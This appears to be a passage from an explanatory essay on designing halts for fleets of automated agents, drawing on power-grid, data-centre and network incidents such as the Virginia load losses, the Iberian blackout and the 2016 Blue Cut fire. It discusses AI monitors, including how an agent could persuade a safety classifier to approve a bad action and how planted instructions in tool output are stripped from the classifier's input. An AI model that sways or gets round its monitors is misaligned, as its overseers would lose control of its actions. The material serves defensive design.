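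The monitor may still be better than human approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among their permission prompts. The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own code.

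A monitor's verdict can help halt a session only if it arrives before the session ends. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that OpenAI's monitor for its internal agents reviewed each session after it had ended. Such a monitor can uncover a pattern of misconduct and justify halting later sessions, but it cannot prevent damage in the session it reviews.

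### When a halt is worth its cost

The right limit depends on the cost of each error. Let P be the probability that a real fault is under way, given everything the detector shows. Let C_false be the harm from a needless halt, and C_miss the harm that a halt would have prevented. On average, halting costs (1−P) × C_false and carrying on costs P × C_miss. Halting is the cheaper choice when

P × C_miss > (1−P) × C_false, which is the same as P > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

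Evidence that justifies halting one agent may be too weak to justify halting the fleet. Suppose a needless halt of one invoice agent costs $100 and a missed fault costs $9,900. The firm should then halt the agent whenever the probability of a real fault exceeds 1%. Now suppose the breaker halts all 1,000 agents. A needless halt costs $1 million, because the server agents stop halfway through their changes, and a missed fault among the 400 invoice agents costs about $4 million. The firm should then halt the fleet only when the probability of a real fault exceeds 20%.

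The rule uses the probability of a fault, but an anomaly score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of one. The firm has to check its past data to see how often scores that high coincided with real faults.

Firms can easily underestimate C_false. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) lists two harms that spurious trips cause in chemical plants besides lost production. Operators who stop trusting a safety system may bypass it, and each needless restart gives people another chance to make a mistake.

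Firms can also overestimate C_miss by including harm that a halt can no longer prevent. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a response could still achieve in simulated robot tasks. The researchers saved the state of each run at regular intervals, then replayed the run from each saved point with different responses. In one set of tests, 14 of 66 failed runs contained a point from which carrying on had roughly an even or better chance of success. When the robot could also use a scripted recovery move, the number rose to 34. In other tests, the recovery move made success less likely.

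The same study calculated that a stop-and-reset rule could halt only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs before the needless resets wasted more time than the early stops saved, even if it flagged every failure immediately. This tolerance is so low because a failed run in the study only wastes time until it reaches a time limit. If a failure could injure someone, C_miss would be much larger and many more false stops would be acceptable.

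*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) applies a rule of the same form to AI agents. Intervention raises the success rate only if the agent's failure rate exceeds d/(r+d), where r is the share of failing runs that an intervention rescues and d is the share of succeeding runs that it ruins. The paper's monitoring model predicted failure well, with an AUROC of 0.94. Yet on a question-answering test, even in the best case, its interventions cut one agent's success rate from 64% to 38.5%.

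The same monitor helped on simulated household tasks. A pilot with 50 tasks gave r = 12% and d = 56%, so intervening would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time, and it was failing 89% of the time. In the full test, interventions raised its success rate by 2.8 percentage points. These interventions undid the agent's last action or gave it a warning, so the figures do not apply directly to halts, but they do show that a detector's accuracy is not enough to decide whether acting on its output will help.

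### Why most trips can be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false trips if real faults are rare. Suppose a real fault occurs in one hour out of 10,000, and the detector catches 99% of faults and trips falsely in 0.1% of normal hours. A million hours then contain 100 fault hours, of which the detector catches 99. The other 999,900 hours produce about 1,000 false trips. Only 99 of about 1,099 trips, or 9%, are real.

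Even a detector that never missed a fault would raise the share of real trips only to 9.1%. Cutting the false-trip rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise it to about 50%. At 9%, a trip justifies halting one invoice agent in the example above, where the threshold was 1%, but not the fleet, where it was 20%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. If a detector caught all 20 but also raised false alarms on one in 100,000 records, only two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At one in 1,000, about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would then respond to an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm costs too much, but a detector whose alarms everyone ignores is useless.

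The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's classifier. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a false-positive rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17% would mean that only about 17% of its blocks were correct. This is tolerable because each false block does little harm. The agent receives the reason for the block and can look for another way to proceed. Stopping the agent and having a person take over is more disruptive, so it requires more evidence, either three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

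Checking a second detector is another way to get more evidence. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and also trips. If the two err independently, the probability of a real fault rises from 9% to 99%. If they share a tenth of their false trips, it rises to only 49%.

### Voting among detectors

Chemical plants and refineries have long combined detectors by letting them vote. Two international standards govern these safety systems, IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general and IEC 61511 for the process industries. *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018), from the engineering consultancy Kenexis, explains that in "2oo3", or two-out-of-three, the first number is how many detectors must vote for a trip and the second is how many there are. *Verification of the IEC 61508 PFH formula for 2oo3 configuration* (2020) describes 2oo3 as commonly used in the process industry.

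In the table, a single detector is assumed to have a 1% chance in each check of tripping when there is no fault, and a 1% chance of missing a fault when there is one.

| Arrangement | False trips, independent errors | False trips, a tenth of errors shared | Missed trips, independent errors | Missed trips, a tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
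| One-out-of-two (1oo2) | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| Two-out-of-two (2oo2) | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| Two-out-of-three (2oo3) | 0.0003 | 0.0012 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |

With one-out-of-two (1oo2) voting, either detector can halt the system, so missed trips become rare but false trips nearly double compared with a single detector. With 2oo2, both must agree, which has the opposite effect. With 2oo3, any two of three detectors must agree, which reduces both errors. But PTQ (2024), a trade magazine for refiners, points out that 2oo3 is no better than 1oo2 at avoiding missed trips or than 2oo2 at avoiding false ones.

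For 2oo3, a false trip requires at least two of the three detectors to err. If each errs independently with probability p = 0.01, the probability of a false trip is 3p²(1−p) + p³, or about 0.0003. If the detectors share a tenth of their errors, the beta-factor model splits the 0.01 into a shared part of 0.001, which trips all three at once, and an independent part of 0.009 for each detector. The independent parts cause a false trip with probability of about 0.0002, and the shared part adds 0.001, for a total of about 0.0012, roughly four times the probability with fully independent errors.

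Shared errors most increase the type of failure that an arrangement was meant to reduce. exida, which certifies safety equipment, notes that they raise false trips under 2oo2 and missed trips under 1oo2. The table shows the same pattern, with each rising roughly elevenfold.

IEC 61511 requires designers to state the highest false-trip rate they will accept, but Ye points out that neither standard gives a formula for calculating it. His own formula for 2oo3 is

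6(1−β)²λ² × MDT + βλ,

where λ is the rate at which one detector trips falsely, MDT is the average time to repair it and β is the shared portion of the errors. The repair time matters because one false vote does nothing unless another arrives before someone clears it. If each detector trips falsely once a year, repairs take eight hours and β = 0.1, independent errors halt the plant about once in 225 years. Shared errors halt it once in ten.

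Designers also have to decide how to count a detector that goes silent. In a 2oo3 system, counting its silence as a vote to trip leaves a 1oo2 system, because one more vote is enough. Counting it as a vote to carry on leaves a 2oo2 system, because both remaining detectors must agree. Stopping by default therefore makes false halts more likely during a repair, while running by default makes missed halts more likely.

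Voting does little to prevent false trips when all the detectors read the same feed. If nine-tenths of their errors come from the feed, 2oo3 voting lowers the false-trip probability only from 0.01 to about 0.009, and adding more detectors would not bring it below that. Even if all 1,000 of the firm's agents voted on the anomaly score, the result would be about as reliable as a single vote.

### What makes a second signal independent

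Two signals are dependent if they go wrong for the same reasons. Agreement alone does not show this, because two good signals should agree when there is a real fault. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish the root cause of such failures, which is what goes wrong, from the coupling factor, which exposes several units to it. For the UK air traffic system and its backup, the coupling factor was the software they shared.

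A designer can look for coupling factors by tracing each signal to its origin. Two dashboards that draw on one database count as one signal, and so may two data vendors that buy from the same supplier. A detector that measures something different is usually safer than a copy of the first. For the invoice agents, the bank's record of payments would be a good second signal because it does not pass through the software that computes the anomaly score. The record might not arrive until the next morning, too late to stop a payment, but it would still reveal that the score had been stuck.

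Signals that use different data can still fail together because of their software. Two detectors tuned on the same past incidents may both miss a new kind of fault, and an update installed on both at the same time can break both. Monitoring models can also fail together, since leading language models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

Agents can also link the signals if they can influence what the detectors read. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from its classifier's input so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve a bad action. It also removes tool output, where an attacker may have planted instructions. Without this context, the classifier cannot tell, for example, whether the agent found a job number in a search result or made it up.

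Operators can use records of past trips as a partial check on whether two detectors fail independently. If each detector trips falsely in one hour out of 1,000 and their errors are independent, both should trip falsely in the same hour about once in a million hours, or 114 years. If they share a tenth of their errors, this should happen about every 14 months. A single joint false trip in the first year is therefore strong evidence of a shared cause, but a year without one is only weak evidence that the detectors are independent.

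## How simultaneous halts cause the failure they were meant to prevent

When many units halt together, the rest of the system loses what they were contributing. On a website, that is capacity to serve visitors, and on a power grid, it can be either supply of electricity or demand for it. The remaining units have to absorb the change, which may push them past their own thresholds.

### How a few halts become a total one

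Suppose ten groups of servers share a company's web traffic. Each carries 80 units of load and has a breaker that halts it above 100. If two groups halt, the other eight carry 100 units each, which is within the limit. If three halt, the remaining seven would have to carry about 114 each, so they all halt too. The whole website then goes down, even though every breaker has protected its own servers from overload.

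In general, if N groups each carry a load L and trip above a limit C, then after k halts each surviving group carries NL/(N−k). The system holds as long as this is no more than C, which is the same as

k ≤ N(1 − L/C).

With L = 80 and C = 100, the system can lose two groups. At a busier hour with L = 90, it can lose only one, and at L = 95 it can't lose any. The same false trip can therefore be harmless at night but take down the whole site at midday.

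This makes shared errors more dangerous, because an error that halts just three of the ten groups can take the site down. Suppose each group trips falsely in 1% of hours and stays off for the rest of the hour. If the groups trip independently, three or more will be off together about once a year. If a tenth of their false trips come from a cause that halts all of them, the site will go down every five or six weeks.

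Groups can also trip one after another. When every limit was 100, the system could survive two halts. Suppose instead that one group has a limit of 85, two have a limit of 95 and the other seven have a limit of 110. The average limit rises to 104.5, but a single halt can now shut down every group. If one of the seven strongest groups halts, the other nine carry 89 each, which trips the weakest. The remaining eight carry 100 each, which trips the two with a limit of 95. The last six would have to carry 133 each, so they trip too.

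Agents that share a queue of work can fail in the same way. Suppose the firm's 400 invoice agents each handle 20 invoices an hour, and a detector halts any agent that handles more than 25, because a sudden burst of payments can indicate fraud. The firm can lose up to 80 agents without pushing the rest over the limit. If a false trip halts 100, the other 300 take on nearly 27 invoices an hour each, and their detectors halt them as well. The halts spread only if the work passes to the other agents. If the invoices wait for the halted agents to return, the rest keep working and some suppliers get paid late.

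### Virginia, July 2024: three dips in a minute

On a power grid, a halt can do harm by removing demand. At every moment, generators have to produce as much power as customers use. If a large amount of demand disappears, the generators speed up and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz. Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines.

NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes a failure on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia, which has a dense cluster of data centres. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects equipment from surges, failed and left a permanent short circuit. Utilities commonly set a tripped line to switch itself back on, because many faults are over in a moment. Automatic switches at each end of this line tried to reconnect it three times, with the first attempt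 at both ends at once. The short circuit was still there, so each attempt caused another fault, making six in 82 seconds, including the original. The relays cleared every fault correctly, in 42 to 66 milliseconds. During the faults, the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

Data centres protect themselves against such dips with uninterruptible power supplies, which take over instantly from the grid. The common type uses batteries and returns the load to the grid automatically once the voltage recovers. Another type uses a flywheel and a diesel engine, and someone typically has to switch the load back by hand. With either type, some data centres also count the dips. If there are too many within a set period, typically three in one minute, the site moves to backup power and stays there until someone reconnects it.

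When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, all of it data-centre demand disconnected by the data centres' own equipment. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025), a set of NERC slides, reports that the loss was spread over about 60 connection points at 25 to 30 substations. Each point lost between 2 and 85 megawatts, less than 6% of the total.

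Unlike the stuck feed in the firm with 1,000 agents, the signal here was accurate, and the voltage had dipped three times. But the rule wrongly treated the dips as a sign of a failing grid. Three dips in a minute can be a sign of one, and a data centre would then have good reason to disconnect. These dips, however, came from a single broken line that the relays were isolating correctly. The utility's attempts to restore the line caused the dips that the data centres were counting.

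A slightly higher threshold of five dips would not have been reached, because by NERC's timings no 60-second period contained more than four. To choose that number, a data centre's designer would have had to know how the utility restores its lines. The dips reached many sites at once, so every site with the typical rule reached its limit of three at the same time.

The grid coped, with frequency peaking at 60.047 hertz and taking about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators brought it down by disconnecting capacitor banks, which raise voltage. NERC saw the event mainly as a warning, because grid planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large generators but not for a loss of demand on this scale.

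### Virginia, July 2026: demand leaves in two waves

It happened again on 17 February 2025 and 22 July 2026. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, puts the 2025 loss at about 1,500 megawatts. Utility Dive gave a figure of 1,800 megawatts for what is apparently the same event. The 2026 loss was about 3,800 megawatts, the largest PJM has experienced.

The 2026 event began when a conductor pulled loose from a 230-kilovolt line at a joint that had apparently overheated because its bolts were badly tightened. Two weeks later, the local utility, Dominion, presented a timeline, which PJM published with Wharton (2026) in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*. Dominion marked its findings as preliminary and planned a formal root-cause analysis for September.

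| Time | What Dominion recorded |
|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | The line trips, switches back on at once and trips again |
| 07:56:25 and 07:56:30 | Each end of the line switches back on and trips again |
| 07:56:33 | Data centres drop 2,970 megawatts |
| 07:57:25 and 07:57:30 | Each end tries once more, then stays off |
| 07:57:40 | Data centres drop another 1,099 megawatts, and a capacitor bank disconnects |
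| 07:57:54 and 07:58:14 | Two more capacitor banks disconnect |
| 07:59:05 and 07:59:55 | Two reactors, devices that lower voltage, connect |

PJM and Dominion attribute the second loss to the first. When the first data centres stopped drawing power from the grid, the voltage rose. Equipment meant to protect other data centres from such disturbances then moved them to backup power too.

One way to judge the danger of such a chain is by how many more megawatts disconnect for each megawatt already lost. Here, the loss of 2,970 megawatts caused another 1,099 to disconnect, a ratio of about 0.37. A chain shrinks at each step and dies out if the ratio is below one, but if it is above one, the chain grows until little is left to disconnect, as happened when three halted server groups brought down seven others. The 0.37 ratio comes from a single event in which automatic equipment and operators were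 already lowering the voltage, so it doesn't show how close the grid came to a runaway chain.

The explanation is plausible but unsettled. Two more attempts to restore the line failed 10 and 15 seconds before the second loss, so voltage dips may have contributed as well as high voltage. The reported times and amounts also do not match. PJM's chart shows demand across its region already down by 3,779 megawatts at 07:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion's second loss, and Dominion's two losses add up to 4,069 megawatts, more than any published total. Some sites may have returned to the grid between the two losses, or the two companies' measurements may have different delays.

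Neither company has said whether the three-dip rule was triggered again. It could have been, because the line had tripped four times in the 24 seconds before the first loss. But customers moved their load back to the grid within 30 minutes, while most of the load lost in 2024 stayed off the grid for hours. This suggests either faster manual reconnection or a different cause.

Frequency reached 60.092 hertz, about twice as far above normal as in 2024. Dominion's demand fell by 22% within a minute. PJM brought its supply and demand back within the required range in nine minutes, and the rules allow 30. In August it said that the grid had not experienced significant reliability impacts. In November, when PJM (2026) asked for new rules on data centres, it described the same kind of event as a serious threat to the grid. The two statements are compatible, since the first is about the outcome and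 the second about the risk, but PJM had more reason to stress the risk once it was arguing for the rules.

### The Blue Cut fire: a false reading that came true

Unlike the data centres in Virginia, which read the voltage correctly, solar plants in southern California disconnected in 2016 partly because their equipment misread the grid. On 16 August, smoke and heat from the Blue Cut wildfire caused a series of short circuits on transmission lines. In the worst of the resulting disturbances, the grid lost nearly 1,200 megawatts of solar power, although the short circuits had not cut off any of the solar plants.

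NERC's 2017 report on the disturbance traced about 700 megawatts of the loss to a false frequency reading. Inverters convert the direct current from solar panels to the alternating current that the grid uses, and they estimate the grid's frequency from the shape of the voltage wave. The short circuit distorted the wave for a few hundredths of a second, and many inverters calculated a frequency below 57 hertz, low enough to make them disconnect immediately. The grid's actual frequency was close to 60 hertz. Most of the remaining loss came from inverters that were set to pause when the voltage fell.

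The loss of almost 1,200 megawatts of supply then lowered the real frequency to about 59.87 hertz, making the inverters' false reading partly true. The frequency was still far above the inverters' limit, so no chain reaction followed. On a smaller grid, or with far more solar power behaving the same way, the real drop could have been large enough to trip other equipment that was measuring frequency accurately.

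PJM sees its problem with data centres as a repeat of an earlier one with wind and solar inverters. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, pointed out that the inverters also used to disconnect during minor disturbances because of how their owners had set them. PJM and its members adopted voluntary guidelines for inverters in 2019.

### The Iberian blackout: a chain that did not stop

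On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in a cascade driven by high voltage. Late that morning, power had begun to swing across the European grid. Operators took steps that calmed the swings but also raised the voltage in Spain. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened an expert panel to investigate the blackout.

Just before 12:33, generators in Spain began to disconnect. Some had been helping to hold the voltage down by absorbing *reactive power*, the part of the power flow that sustains voltage but does no useful work. When they disconnected, the voltage rose, which tripped more generators and raised the voltage further. Within about half a minute, the Iberian Peninsula had lost power.

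A halt can correct the quantity its detector measures while making another one worse. As generators tripped, the grid's frequency fell, and automatic relays disconnected customers to bring demand back into line with the remaining supply. This is the right response to low frequency, but it also lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage, and high voltage was tripping the generators.

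The data centres in Virginia used power and the generators in Spain supplied it, but in both places their disconnection raised the voltage. The chain faded after two steps in Virginia, while in Spain it continued until the grid collapsed. The Spanish government's investigation concluded that some plants had disconnected before the voltage reached the level at which the rules allowed them to. If so, tighter compliance would have slowed the chain, but plants that followed the rules would still have disconnected once the voltage was high enough.

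### The Facebook outage: when every site blames itself

Facebook disappeared from the internet for about six hours on 4 October 2021. According to the company, a command issued during routine maintenance accidentally disconnected the network that links its data centres. An auditing tool should have blocked the command but had a bug.

Facebook's name servers, the machines that tell browsers where to find its sites, were in many smaller facilities. Each facility regularly checked whether it could reach the data centres. If it couldn't, it stopped announcing itself to the internet, so that users would reach a different facility. The rule is sensible when one facility loses its connection. That day, every facility lost its connection to the data centres at the same moment, and each one stopped announcing itself as if it were the only one affected. The name servers were still running, but nobody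 could reach them.

The facilities failed together because they all relied on the same test, which could not distinguish a fault in a facility from a fault in the network they shared. Overload played no part. Amazon's load balancer handles simultaneous failures by ignoring its health checks when every server fails them.

The withdrawal made the outage harder to repair, although Facebook would have been down even if the name servers had stayed visible, because the data centres were unreachable. Facebook's engineers relied on internal tools that needed the same name servers, so the halt disabled much of what they would have used to investigate and repair the fault. They had to send people to the data centres, where building security slowed them down.

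### The case for each trip

Much of the equipment in these cases did what its owner wanted. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services writing in his own name, makes this argument about data centres in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. He writes that switching to backup power is a success for the data centre itself, because the computers keep running and no transaction is lost. In his view, "no individual setting was wrong". Designers chose cautious limits when data centres were too small to noticeably affect the grid, then copied the designs from site to site.

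The depth of the dips partly supports him. Bauer reports that data centres are designed to the ITIC curve, an industry guideline under which computer equipment should tolerate a complete loss of voltage for 20 milliseconds, or a fall to 70% of normal for half a second. In the dips of July 2024, the voltage fell to 40% of normal or lower for at least 42 milliseconds. The voltage inside a building can differ from the voltage on the transmission line, but a designer could not safely have left the computers unprotected against such a dip.

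This justifies switching to batteries for a few seconds, but not staying off the grid for hours. Most of the lasting damage in 2024 came from the rule that kept sites disconnected. Savalia agrees that operators should abandon such rules.

Bernabeu of PJM says that data centres are "too sensitive" and disconnect too early. Savalia denies that sensitivity was the problem in 2024 and blames a lack of coordination between two protection schemes, the utility's repeated attempts to restore the line and the data centres' counting rule. The evidence for 2024 favours Savalia, since 1,260 of the 1,500 megawatts disconnected at the third dip. It is too early to say for 2026, but if high voltage did cause the second loss, the limits at which equipment disconnects matter as well as the counting rule.

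### Where the private and the system's interests part

Leaving the grid needlessly costs a data centre very little. Suppose a needless move to backup power costs a site $1,000 in fuel and wear, while staying connected during a real failure costs it $10 million in lost work. Under the rule that compares the costs of the two errors, the site should leave whenever the probability of a real failure exceeds 0.01%, as it does in almost any disturbance.

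The rule leads to a different decision if it includes the harm a needless halt does to everyone else. Generators have to cut their output abruptly, and operators have to bring the voltage down before it damages equipment or causes more trips. None of this appears as a problem in the data centre's own records, which Savalia thinks is why the industry took so long to treat it as one.

Even a conscientious owner would have little reason to be the only one to stay connected. Suppose 60 sites each draw 25 megawatts from a grid that can absorb a sudden loss of at most 1,000 megawatts. Forty sites can disconnect safely, but the forty-first causes a blackout. One site's choice changes the outcome only if exactly 40 of the other 59 disconnect. In every other case, staying connected exposes the site's computers to the disturbance without helping the grid. Real grids have no exact threshold, but the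 harm grows with the number of sites that disconnect, which no single site controls.

Staying connected also costs money. Savalia lists installing fault recorders, running tests that raise and lower the voltage by 10% while the computers are running, and making design changes that can take years. He concedes that some existing sites cannot do it at all. The benefits go mostly to the grid and its other customers.

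The owners share some of the risk. A data centre depends on the grid once its fuel runs out, and Savalia argues that large disconnections also hurt the industry politically. Grid operators offer quicker connections to customers who agree to cut demand on request, and he doubts that they will trust companies that have just disconnected 3 gigawatts of demand without being asked. He urges data centres to help write the rules before others impose them, so he has reason to emphasize these shared interests. They do not seem to have been enough to prevent large disconnections. NERC counted two data-centre disconnections of more than 1 gigawatt in 2025, according to POWER Magazine, and the largest yet came the following summer.

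Regulators no longer rely on the owners' self-interest. Six days before the 2026 event, the federal energy regulator ordered NERC to write binding standards for data centres. NERC and PJM both sent proposals to the regulator in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). In August, Wharton expected that NERC's first standards would not set a minimum disturbance that data centres must tolerate, and that this requirement would follow in 2027. PJM asked for its own requirement to take effect in January 2027, with a year for existing sites to comply.

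PJM's proposal covers sites of 50 megawatts or more. The 60 or so connection points that dropped out in 2024 lost an average of 25 megawatts each. Several points may belong to one site, so the rule could still cover many of them. But a size limit targets customers that could disturb the grid on their own, and the 2024 loss came from many smaller losses at the same moment.

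## Rules that keep one bad signal from halting everything

Standards like the one PJM proposed specify which disturbances each site must tolerate. A firm that owns all its agents can also decide how they halt as a group. It can make them slow down before they stop, give them different thresholds or separate feeds, halt only the agents a fault can reach, or cap how many halt at once. Each rule helps with only some bad signals, and some rules make a real emergency worse.

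### Slowing down before stopping

If a breaker can only halt an agent or leave it alone, every trip is expensive. A *graded response* adds cheaper steps in between. The firm with 1,000 agents might use these four:

| Step | Invoice agents | Server agents |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Pay at half the usual rate | Change one machine at a time |
| Block new actions | Prepare payments but don't send them | Finish the current change and start no others |
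| Pause | Stop and keep the queue | Stop at once and keep a record of unfinished work |
| Shut down | Lose access to the bank account | Lose their passwords |

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a similar scheme for markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Monitors would watch for signs such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, or one group taking an unusual share of computing resources. At the mildest level, the market would charge the agents involved more per transaction or limit how often they can use its services. At the most severe, it would pause all non-essential activity until someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. The proposal dates from December 2025 and includes no test results.

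A higher price per transaction deters an agent that weighs costs, but not one that is stuck in a loop or that an intruder is using to spend its owner's money. A rate limit slows all three, so it works on more kinds of fault.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a two-step response to drift in AI agents at banks. Their monitor measures how far an agent's written reasoning has moved from an approved baseline. If the drift passes a limit, a person reviews a sample of the reasoning while the agent keeps working. If it passes one and a half times the limit, the agent goes offline. They argue that no single limit is suitable for deciding both when to review an agent and when to halt it.

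Their scheme also takes an agent offline if nobody resolves its flag by a deadline, which is two days for the riskiest agents. This could turn a mass false alarm into a delayed mass halt. If a bad signal flagged 1,000 of these agents and reviewers could clear 100 a day, about 800 would go offline together after two days. Mass false flags are easy to produce. In the paper's simulation, a common but mistaken way of setting the limit flagged about 90% of the healthy agents in the riskiest class.

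A graded response also gives no protection if the signal jumps straight to its maximum, because a feed stuck at 1 exceeds the limits for all four steps in a single reading. The firm could make agents spend ten minutes at each step and require evidence from another source before the last two. But then a real fault would do harm for longer, since an invoice agent at half speed still makes half as many wrong payments as at full speed.

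### Different thresholds: the German 50.2-hertz problem

Germany had to change the settings of hundreds of thousands of solar installations because they were all set to switch off at the same grid frequency. The European grid runs at 50 hertz. Under rules introduced in 2005 and 2006, generators on the low-voltage network had to switch off immediately if a surplus of power pushed the frequency up to 50.2 hertz. Michael Döring, of the energy consultancy Ecofys, writes that solar power played a negligible role in Germany at the time. By 2012 the country had about 31 gigawatts of solar power, around 70% of it on the low-voltage network.

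The rule made sense for a single rooftop, because a generator should stop when there is too much power. But all the inverters measured the same frequency and would have stopped together. *Grid-related ancillary services*, from the German economics ministry (BMWi), gives a possible loss of around 9 gigawatts, and Döring's worst case is about 14. The European grid had reserves for a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts, so a small surplus of power could have become a large shortage. The frequency in Germany had already reached 50.2 hertz during major disturbances in 2003 and 2006.

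Every inverter would have measured the frequency correctly, so more accurate instruments would not have helped. In July 2012 the government ordered a retrofit through the *Systemstabilitätsverordnung* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2012). The preferred fix was for each inverter to reduce its output gradually as the frequency rose. If a low-voltage inverter could not do this without being replaced, it received a new cut-off at one of eight values from 50.3 to 51.0 hertz, or from 50.25 to 50.95 hertz if it had finer settings. The ordinance required these values to be spread evenly across the affected capacity. It also required inverters to wait at least 30 seconds before reconnecting, so that they would not switch on and off repeatedly.

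Spreading the cut-offs makes a large group of on-off devices behave almost like one device that reduces its output gradually. If 9 gigawatts are spread evenly over eight cut-offs, each one removes about 1.1 gigawatts, well within the reserve. If the grid has a surplus of 2 gigawatts, shutting off the first two groups removes it, the frequency stops rising, and the other six groups keep running.

This works because each halt lowers the frequency the other inverters measure. Germany had the opposite problem at 49.5 hertz, where BMWi counted 27 gigawatts of wind, biomass and other plants that would shut down automatically. A low frequency means the grid is short of power, so each plant that shuts down pushes the frequency closer to the next plant's cut-off. Different cut-offs would only have made the plants shut down one after another. The government therefore amended the ordinance to keep these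 plants connected down to 47.5 hertz.

Overloaded agents that share a queue are in the same position as these plants, so spreading their limits would not stop a cascade.

Changing a threshold after installation was slow and expensive. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), from the grid forum of Germany's electrical engineering association, estimated that retrofitting about 315,000 systems would cost €65 million to €175 million. Most systems needed a site visit, and installers could handle only 8,500 to 11,000 a month. pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) attributes delays to the number of parties involved, including network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers.

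The ordinance set a final deadline of December 2014 for these solar systems. Döring, Beier and colleagues (2018) reported that the 50.2-hertz retrofit was complete in a study for the economics ministry, *Einordnung des Verhaltens dezentraler Erzeugungsanlagen bei Frequenzabweichungen*. They estimated that low-voltage plants supplying 2.65 to 3.35 gigawatts could still have critical settings, close to the European target of at most 3.16 gigawatts. They noted that nobody knew exactly how plants with scattered cut-offs and undefined delays would affect the grid when the frequency was high.

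The same study simulated the effect of the plants that still had the old cut-off, about 12 gigawatts in total. In a scenario with low demand and strong sunshine, an export cable failed and left a surplus of 2 gigawatts. When the frequency reached 50.2 hertz, almost 6 gigawatts of generation disconnected. This pushed the frequency below 49.8 hertz, where more plants disconnected. Twelve seconds after the cable failed, the frequency fell below 49.5 hertz, and the disconnections grew to almost 17 gigawatts. Only cutting off customers could have stopped the decline.

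The researchers chose that scenario by hand, and their data for a whole year showed less severe effects. A cable failure would have pushed the frequency past 50.2 hertz in almost 400 hours of the year, all at night, when at most 650 megawatts would have disconnected. They therefore rated the remaining risk from high frequency as low.

The firm could spread its agents' thresholds evenly over ten values from 0.86 to 0.95. If heavy business then raised the score to 0.91, about half the agents would halt instead of all of them. But some agents would halt at 0.87, a score that previously halted none of them. A feed stuck at 1 would still halt every agent.

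Random delays can keep a brief feed failure from halting every agent. Suppose each agent waits a random time of up to ten minutes after an alarm, then halts only if the score is still above the limit. A one-minute glitch would halt about 100 of the 1,000 agents, because only about a tenth of them would check the score during that minute. A feed that stayed broken for ten minutes would halt them all. But in a real emergency, the agents would keep working an average of five minutes longer.

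### Dividing the fleet into cells

Even with different thresholds and random delays, all the agents depend on one feed. The firm can reduce that dependence by dividing the agents into *cells*, groups that each have their own feed, detector and limit. With ten cells of 100 agents each, one stuck feed directly halts at most 100 agents.

The firm can divide the agents by job or mix the jobs in each cell. If the invoice agents have their own score, trouble among them no longer halts the server agents, but a fault in their feed still stops all payments. If each cell contains 40 invoice agents, 30 stock agents and 30 server agents, a bad feed halts only a tenth of the agents on each job, but a real invoice problem would also halt the stock and server agents in every cell it reached.

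Giving each job in each cell its own score would solve both problems, but the firm would have to maintain 30 feeds. If each feed stuck once a year, the firm would have a stuck feed about every 12 days instead of once a year, though each failure would affect only 30 or 40 agents. The scores would probably also be noisier, since each would draw on less data.

Cloud companies already divide servers in this way. AWS groups the servers behind its Network Load Balancer into zones. If a zone has no healthy servers, the load balancer withdraws that zone's address and users go to the others. It ignores the health checks only if every zone fails. Tomašev and colleagues propose a stricter division for AI agents. In their design, an agent that runs code could call an agent with access to data in another part of the market only through a slow, monitored gateway.

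Cells protect each other only if they don't share the component that fails. Cloudsoft's *Consequences of bad health checks in AWS Application Load Balancer* describes a website whose application servers all used one database, and each server's health check required a response from it. When heavy load slowed the database, the servers failed their checks, so the load balancer removed them and another system began to replace them. The site was unavailable for a few minutes. With no visitors, the database recovered, the checks passed and traffic returned, which overloaded it again. The cycle was shorter than the 15 minutes of downtime needed to trigger an alert, so no staff were called.

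The health check itself was the problem, and dividing those servers into ten cells would not have helped, since every cell would have queried the same slow database. AWS's *Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing* distinguishes checks on whether a server is running, on its own condition and on the outside services it needs. According to *Health Checks and Readiness*, an engineering handbook that quotes Amazon's guidance, Amazon's teams tend to base fast automatic removal on a server's own condition and leave failures of shared services to central systems that can react more carefully.

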